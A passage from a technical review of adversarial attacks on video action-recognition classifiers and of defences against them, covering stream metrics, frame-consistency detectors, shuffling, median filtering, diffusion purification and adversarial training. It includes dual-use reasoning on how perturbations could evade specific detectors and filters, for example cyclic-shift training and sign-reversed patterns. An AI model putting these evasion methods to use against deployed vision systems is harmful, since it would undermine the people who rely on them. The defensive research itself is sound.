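| 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The classifier misclassifies every clip, so the attack success rate is 100%, but the smoothed label is still "fall". An attack that produced "sit" every time with the same scores would hide the event. Li and colleagues describe the attacker's goal on a stream as a low score for the true class in every window. Their experiments measure how often C3D gives the wrong label, which is easier to achieve.

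### What a test on a stream should report

A stream test should give the success rate at each offset as well as the average. One perturbation might fool a classifier on 75% of clips at every offset, while another fools it on all clips at 12 of 16 offsets and on none at the other four, so both average 75%. If the clips lie end to end, the second perturbation either works for as long as the system runs or never works. The success rate at the worst offset shows the difference, since it is 75% for the first perturbation and zero for the second.

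Counting the clips that the attack fools at every offset is also useful. If half the clips are vulnerable only at offsets 0 to 7 and the other half only at offsets 8 to 15, the success rate is 50% at every offset, but no clip is vulnerable at all of them. The lipstick clip that the DUP fooled at only four offsets would count as a failure on this stricter measure.

Evaluators should count events after smoothing, using the stride and alarm rule of the system under attack. A test on untrimmed video would include clips that contain only the beginning or end of an action, and could also record which wrong labels appear. Li and colleagues point out that an operator might notice if a baseball player's swing became "applying makeup", or if consecutive clips received unrelated labels. A per-clip success rate counts these errors the same as plausible mistakes.

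One of the two parts of delay is the time needed to compute the perturbation. On an A100 graphics processor, Plinskiy and colleagues measured average processing times ranging from 2.26 seconds per video for TimeSformer to 35.74 for ONE-PEACE. For eight of the 19 models, the average was shorter than a Kinetics video, which lasts roughly ten seconds. That doesn't mean the attacks could keep up with a stream, because they had the whole recording before they started.

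The other part is the time between switching on the perturbation and the smoothed label becoming wrong. In Pony and colleagues' lighting experiment, altered frames took 3.6 seconds to fill the classifier's buffer, and smoothing would add to that delay. A universal perturbation that runs continuously has this delay only at the start.

Errors on other classes matter more when the classifier runs continuously. At 25 frames a second, C3D processes 5,625 back-to-back clips per hour. If these resembled the UCF-101 test clips outside the lipstick class, the clean error rate of 8.2% would produce about 460 wrong labels an hour, and the C-DUP would raise this to about 700. The actual numbers could be very different because little happens in much of a real camera's footage, and smoothing would remove some of the errors. But an operator is more likely to notice a rise in false alarms per hour than a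 four-point drop in clip accuracy.

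## Defences that compare, reorder or clean frames

Nearly all the success rates so far are for undefended classifiers. Neighbouring frames of a clean video look alike, and many classifiers tolerate changes in the order of frames. A defender can use both properties, because a perturbation computed for particular frames in a particular order may stop working if software compares, reorders or filters those frames.

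Hwang and colleagues, who proposed shuffling frames as a defence, measured this difference by filling a whole clip with copies of one of its frames. They did this for clean videos and for videos perturbed with I-FGSM at 4/255, using only videos that all four classifiers labelled correctly when clean.

| Accuracy | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, one frame repeated | 69.1% | 69.4% | 62.3% | 67.4% |
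| Attacked | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Attacked, one frame repeated | 61.1% | 60.4% | 52.9% | 45.9% |

Repeating one attacked frame restores most of the accuracy, even though every copy still carries that frame's perturbation. This is consistent with the low correlations between positions that Li and colleagues found in C3D, because most copies are in positions the perturbation was not computed for.

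How much a filter helps the defender depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access to the classifier may not know about a filter in front of it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker treats the filter and the classifier as one model and computes gradients through both. A defence that fails against adaptive attacks is useful only while it stays secret.

### Detecting disagreement between frames

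*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) detects attacks by rebuilding each frame from an earlier one. It estimates the optical flow between the two, adds random noise to the flow, and warps the earlier frame along it. The resulting pseudo frame should look almost the same as the current frame, so *AdvIT* reports an attack if the classifier's outputs for the two differ strongly.

For action recognition, Xiao and colleagues replace every frame with its pseudo frame. They convert the scores for all frames and classes into one probability distribution for the original video and another for the rebuilt one, then measure the difference between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over both directions. For example, with two classes and one frame, probabilities of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1) give 1.25, while (0.2, 0.8) and (0.25, 0.75) give 0.007.

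They report detecting more than 95% of adversarial frames across several tasks. For action recognition, they tested the sparse attack of Wei, Zhu and Su on a CNN with an LSTM. On object detection, stronger perturbations were harder to detect. Raising the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 32/255 lowered the AUC (the chance that the detector scores a random attacked example above a random clean one) from 98.3% to 83.5%. Comparing with five earlier frames instead of one raised the AUC at 32/255 to 95.15%.

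Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector, and report that the detection rate barely changed. This attacker tries to make both the current frame and its pseudo frames give the wrong output, averaging over 30 random draws of the flow noise, but perturbs only the current frame. The pseudo frames take their pixels from earlier frames, so the attacker can influence them only by distorting the estimated flow. An attacker who perturbs the whole stream can also alter those earlier frames, which is a much easier way to influence the pseudo frames.

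The detector takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, so only the fastest version could check every frame of a stream at 30 frames a second.

*Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) also compares neighbouring frames, then tries to repair the video. According to Lo and Patel's *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020), the repair rebuilds perturbed frames from clean neighbours and removes remaining noise, but it was tested only against black-box attacks. A universal perturbation applied to every frame would leave no clean neighbours to rebuild from.

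*PAT* (2021) trains a network to recognise adversarial frames and reports an attack if it flags at least three in a video. It reaches an AUC of 94.2% on a mixture of sparse and dense attacks. The threshold prevents false alarms, but the detector would miss an attack on a single frame unless it also flagged two clean frames by mistake.

### Whether a steady perturbation would escape

A fixed or smooth perturbation might defeat a detector that looks for disagreement between frames. This is an inference from how AdvIT works, not an experimental result.

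When the scene is still, a fixed pattern such as the 2D-DUP is the same in the current frame and the previous one. The pseudo frame then has the same pattern too, apart from the effect of the flow noise, so the outputs should agree. When the camera pans, warping moves the pattern with the scene, so it no longer lines up with the fixed pattern on the current frame. The outputs will disagree only if the displaced pattern stops fooling the classifier. A perturbation that follows the motion would still line up during a pan, except in newly uncovered areas.

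The flow noise makes fine patterns more likely to fail because it moves neighbouring pixels by slightly different amounts, which can break up the detail. It has no effect on a whole-frame flicker, which adds the same colour offset to every pixel. The flickers that Pony and colleagues made for single videos change so little between frames that each pseudo frame would differ from the current frame by only about two steps out of 255, but their offset-tolerant universal flicker changes abruptly between frames.

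But a perturbation may not need to be smooth to avoid detection. When the detector replaces every frame with a warped copy of the previous one, it also moves the perturbation one frame later. On a motionless scene, this is equivalent to testing the perturbation at a one-frame offset. A C-DUP or an offset-tolerant flicker should still produce a wrong label, probably a similar one, while a perturbation that works only when aligned may fail, which would reveal the attack. Training over cyclic shifts may therefore help an attacker avoid detection as well as cope with unknown clip boundaries. Running AdvIT on these perturbations would test this.

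### Shuffling the frames

Temporal shuffling changes the input instead of checking it. For each position, Hwang and colleagues pick a random starting frame nearby and copy a short run of frames from there. With a range of four frames and runs of three, for example, positions 10 to 12 might receive frames 14 to 16. As a result, some frames appear twice and others are dropped. Hwang and colleagues shuffle each video ten times and combine the results.

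The range and run length differ between classifiers, and Hwang and colleagues chose them from results on clean videos and videos attacked with I-FGSM. These are the accuracies with shuffling:

| Classifier | Clean | I-FGSM | One-frame attack | Flicker | Attacker knows of the shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 94.1% | 97.7% | 82.8% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 89.1% | 95.4% | 80.4% | 94.8% |
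| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 70.3% | 86.5% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 37.6% | 48.3% | 73.3% | 52.2% |

The attack in the last column, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages gradients over random versions of the defence. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it fails because there are too many possible orders to cover. But for all four classifiers, EOT does worse than I-FGSM, which doesn't account for the shuffling. An attacker who knows about the shuffling should do at least as well as one who doesn't, since both can run I-FGSM, so the EOT attack was probably too weak to be a fair test. It was also weaker than I-FGSM on the undefended classifiers.

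*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested shuffling again with a budget of 4/255 on two classifiers, the non-local network (NL) and SlowFast. The test used about 100 videos from each dataset, all of which both classifiers labelled correctly without a defence.

| Classifier and dataset | Clean | PGD, unaware | PGD, adaptive | EOT, adaptive | Temporal translation, unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
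| NL, UCF-101 | 95% | 84.1% | 12.9% | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 93% | 74.2% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| NL, Kinetics-400 | 96% | 86.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 92% | 80.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Hwang and colleagues found that shuffling frames works well against ordinary PGD, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker who includes the shuffling in the attack. Without a defence, PGD left these classifiers between 4% and 9% accurate. Shuffling is easy to include because it only copies frames, so the attacker can assign the derivative for each copy to the frame it came from. The attacker can repeat this over many random orders to find a perturbation that doesn't depend on any single order.

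Temporal translation succeeded without any knowledge of the defence, probably because averaging gradients over shifts reduces the dependence on position that shuffling exploits.

A fixed pattern should also remain effective when frames are shuffled, since every frame carries the same perturbation. Hwang and colleagues used I-FGSM to compute fixed patterns for individual videos, which lowered accuracy on unshuffled frames to 17.9% for I3D, 27.5% for SlowFast, 26.6% for ir-CSN and 8.3% for X3D. Shuffling clean videos reduces accuracy only a little, so the fixed patterns would probably still work on shuffled frames, but this is an inference.

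Shuffling would also reduce accuracy more on actions that depend on motion. Hwang and colleagues trained a small 3D network on artificial videos in which only the direction of movement distinguished eight classes. Complete shuffling reduced its accuracy to 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A gesture recogniser trained on Jester might lose accuracy similarly, though their defence usually moves frames shorter distances than complete shuffling does.

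### Seven attacks on six simple defences

VCR-Bench, by Plinskiy and colleagues, reports similar results for shuffling and also tests a temporal median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its values in neighbouring frames. The table shows attack success rates for three of the seven attacks, averaged over the benchmark's models, and robust accuracy under I-FGSM.

| Defence | I-FGSM success | Robust accuracy, I-FGSM | Korhonen success | Perceptual (LPIPS) success | Clean accuracy, estimated |
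|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 5.2% | 87.5% | 93.0% | 74% |
| Shuffling | 92.8% | 5.3% | 66.3% | 93.3% | 74% |
| Temporal median | 94.6% | 3.8% | 87.8% | 94.5% | 70% |
| Gaussian blur | 92.5% | 5.2% | 49.1% | 91.0% | 68% |
| Flip | 92.6% | 5.5% | 85.2% | 92.6% | 74% |
| Crop and resize | 87.5% | 9.2% | 24.5% | 87.7% | 74% |
| Rotation | 79.4% | 14.0% | 16.8% | 84.2% | 69% |

The published table doesn't give clean accuracy with each defence. The last column estimates it by dividing robust accuracy under StAdv, a weak attack, by the share of StAdv attacks that failed. By this estimate, the median filter lowers clean accuracy by about four points, and it doesn't reduce the success of any attack shown here. Rotation is the best defence against I-FGSM, but even with it the classifier labels only 14% of videos correctly.

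Plinskiy and colleagues say they use adaptive attacks where a defence is differentiable or can be approximated, and mark other results as non-adaptive, but no row of the table is marked this way. The shuffling result is consistent with an adaptive attack, because its 92.8% success rate is close to what Jiang and colleagues found for informed attackers and far from what they found for uninformed ones. Shuffling is also pointless for models such as TSN, because frame order hardly changes how they respond to either the video or the perturbation.

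A small example helps explain why the median fails. Suppose a perturbation adds a repeating pattern of four offsets to a motionless scene, and the filter takes the median over each frame and its two neighbours. The filter removes the pattern (4, 0, 0, 0) completely, leaves a constant (2, 2, 2, 2) unchanged, and turns (2, −2, 2, −2) into (−2, 2, −2, 2), which has the same size but the opposite sign. Averaging would have reduced the size of this alternating pattern by two thirds. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore use values that persist instead of isolated flashes, or compute the alternating pattern with its signs reversed.

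The filter can also remove parts of moving objects. VCR-Bench applies it to the frames already sampled for a clip, which may be far apart in the original video. If a hand occupies a pixel in only one of three sampled frames, the median removes the hand from that pixel, just as it removes a flash.

The benchmark's software also includes JPEG compression, randomised smoothing and two purification methods, VideoPure and FreqPure. The published table omits all four, so it can't be used to check VideoPure's much higher reported accuracy.

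### Cleaning a video with a diffusion model

VideoPure uses a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into realistic video step by step. The defence adds noise to the incoming video to cover the perturbation, then removes the noise to try to recover only the clean content.

Jiang and colleagues preserve more of the video by adding the noise that the model itself predicts instead of random noise. Predicting the noise separately for each frame also preserves the perturbation, and the NL classifier was only 36.6% accurate on UCF-101 under PGD. Using the first frame's predicted noise for every frame raised accuracy to 94.1%. The full method then pushes each intermediate result away from the input while keeping neighbouring frames consistent along the optical flow. The classifier labels all seven results, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

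| Classifier and dataset | Clean | PGD, unaware | PGD, adaptive | Temporal translation, unaware | DiffAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL, UCF-101 | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 55.4% | 89.1% |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 98% | 75.2% | 90.1% | 68.3% | 63.4% |
| NL, Kinetics-400 | 91% | 90% | 98% | 61% | 81% |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 93% | 82% | 91% | 66% | 71% |

These accuracies are far higher than those for shuffling, but the adaptive PGD results are suspicious because a stronger attack should do more damage. In every row, adaptive PGD does less damage than ordinary PGD, even though it takes the defence into account. For NL, accuracy is higher on videos attacked with adaptive PGD than on clean ones. When the budget was raised from 4/255 to 16/255, NL's accuracy on UCF-101 stayed at 100% under adaptive PGD but fell from 94.1% to 73.3% under ordinary PGD.

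The likely explanation is that the adaptive PGD attack uses a poor gradient. It runs the whole defence forwards, but computes derivatives as if the defence left the video unchanged. This shortcut, known as BPDA, avoids differentiating through the diffusion model, but it may be a bad approximation for a defence that deliberately moves the video away from its input. When the step that moves the video was switched off, accuracy fell from 100% to 69.3% under adaptive PGD and rose by one point under ordinary PGD. The step therefore seems to disrupt the attacker's gradient calculation without removing more of the perturbation. Jiang and colleagues say they want to trap the attack in a local optimum.

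DiffAttack, which estimates gradients through the diffusion process, was more effective than adaptive PGD in all four cases. In a test of 30 videos with AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, accuracy was 73.3% with VideoPure and 3.3% with shuffling. VideoPure may well provide real protection, but an attacker can choose the best available method. The lowest accuracy in each row (between 55.4% and 66%) is therefore a better measure of that protection than the averages of 78.9% to 85.9% that Jiang and colleagues report over six attacks, and a better gradient estimate could reduce that minimum further.

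The defence also takes 8.5 seconds per video on a GeForce 3090 graphics card. The classifiers use 32 frames, which last just over a second at 30 frames a second, so the defence is much too slow for a live stream on that hardware.

### Training on perturbed videos

Adversarial training teaches the classifier to correctly label videos that are perturbed during training. The defence becomes part of the weights, so ordinary white-box gradients reflect it. Lo and Patel trained and tested a 3D convolutional network on UCF-101 in this way. Their PGD attack used five steps and a budget of 4/255. They also placed an adversarial rectangle on each frame, or an adversarial border around it, without limiting the change in those pixels.

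| Training | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border | Correct under every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| On PGD videos | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 34.8% |

The last column also includes an attack on 100 scattered pixels in each frame. Training on PGD videos lowers clean accuracy by about ten points and helps mainly against similar attacks. Lo and Patel therefore built MultiBN, which has separate normalisation layers for clean videos, small changes across the picture, and patches or borders, and a second network that chooses among them. The attacker knows the full design, and also trying to mislead the second network didn't make the attacks stronger.

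MultiBN was tested with a short, five-step attack, but its results passed several checks that VideoPure's adaptive PGD results fail. Larger attack budgets lowered MultiBN's accuracy, and an unlimited attack reduced it to zero. On HMDB-51, a smaller action dataset, MultiBN was 51.1% accurate on clean videos and 22.0% under PGD, so its protection varies a lot between datasets.

Unlike shuffling or AdvIT, adversarial training doesn't rely on the perturbation changing between frames. A budget of 4/255 covers any perturbation within that limit, including fixed patterns, smooth patterns and all their cyclic shifts. The five-step attack used in training may not find the worst of these, so robustness to them isn't guaranteed. The universal flickers of Pony and colleagues far exceed the budget.

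Generating perturbations for every training video requires a lot of computation, so Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, use only one gradient step for each. A network trained this way can resist one-step attacks but remain vulnerable to attacks with more steps. To reduce that risk, they separate each video into coarse content and fine detail, move the detail a few frames along the clip, and recombine the two. This should make the network rely less on fine detail, where they say adversarial noise is concentrated. They also train the network to give similar predictions for weakly and strongly altered versions of the same video.

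Wang and colleagues report that their defence achieves an average accuracy of 41.05% under several strong attacks. This is 9.77 points above an earlier defence that combines adversarial training with a restoration network, though the classifiers still misclassify more than half of the attacked videos. They also report a speed improvement of nearly 490%, and their experiments cover convolutional networks and transformers on UCF-101 and HMDB-51.

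### Randomised smoothing and the length of a clip

Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to many copies of a video, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, the method guarantees that no perturbation below a certain l₂ norm can change the result, except for a small chance of error in estimating the margin. Hwang and colleagues included smoothing in their comparison, but measured its accuracy under attack rather than its guaranteed accuracy. On I3D, its accuracy was 77.9% on clean videos, 44.4% under I-FGSM and 55.1% under EOT, the same attack that was too weak against shuffling.

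Guarantees of this kind become harder to use as clips get longer. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l₂ norm of 8/255 times the square root of the number of values, which is about 6.1 for one C3D frame and 24.3 for the full 16-frame clip. A guarantee that just covers such a change to a single frame would need four times the radius to cover the same change to the whole clip.
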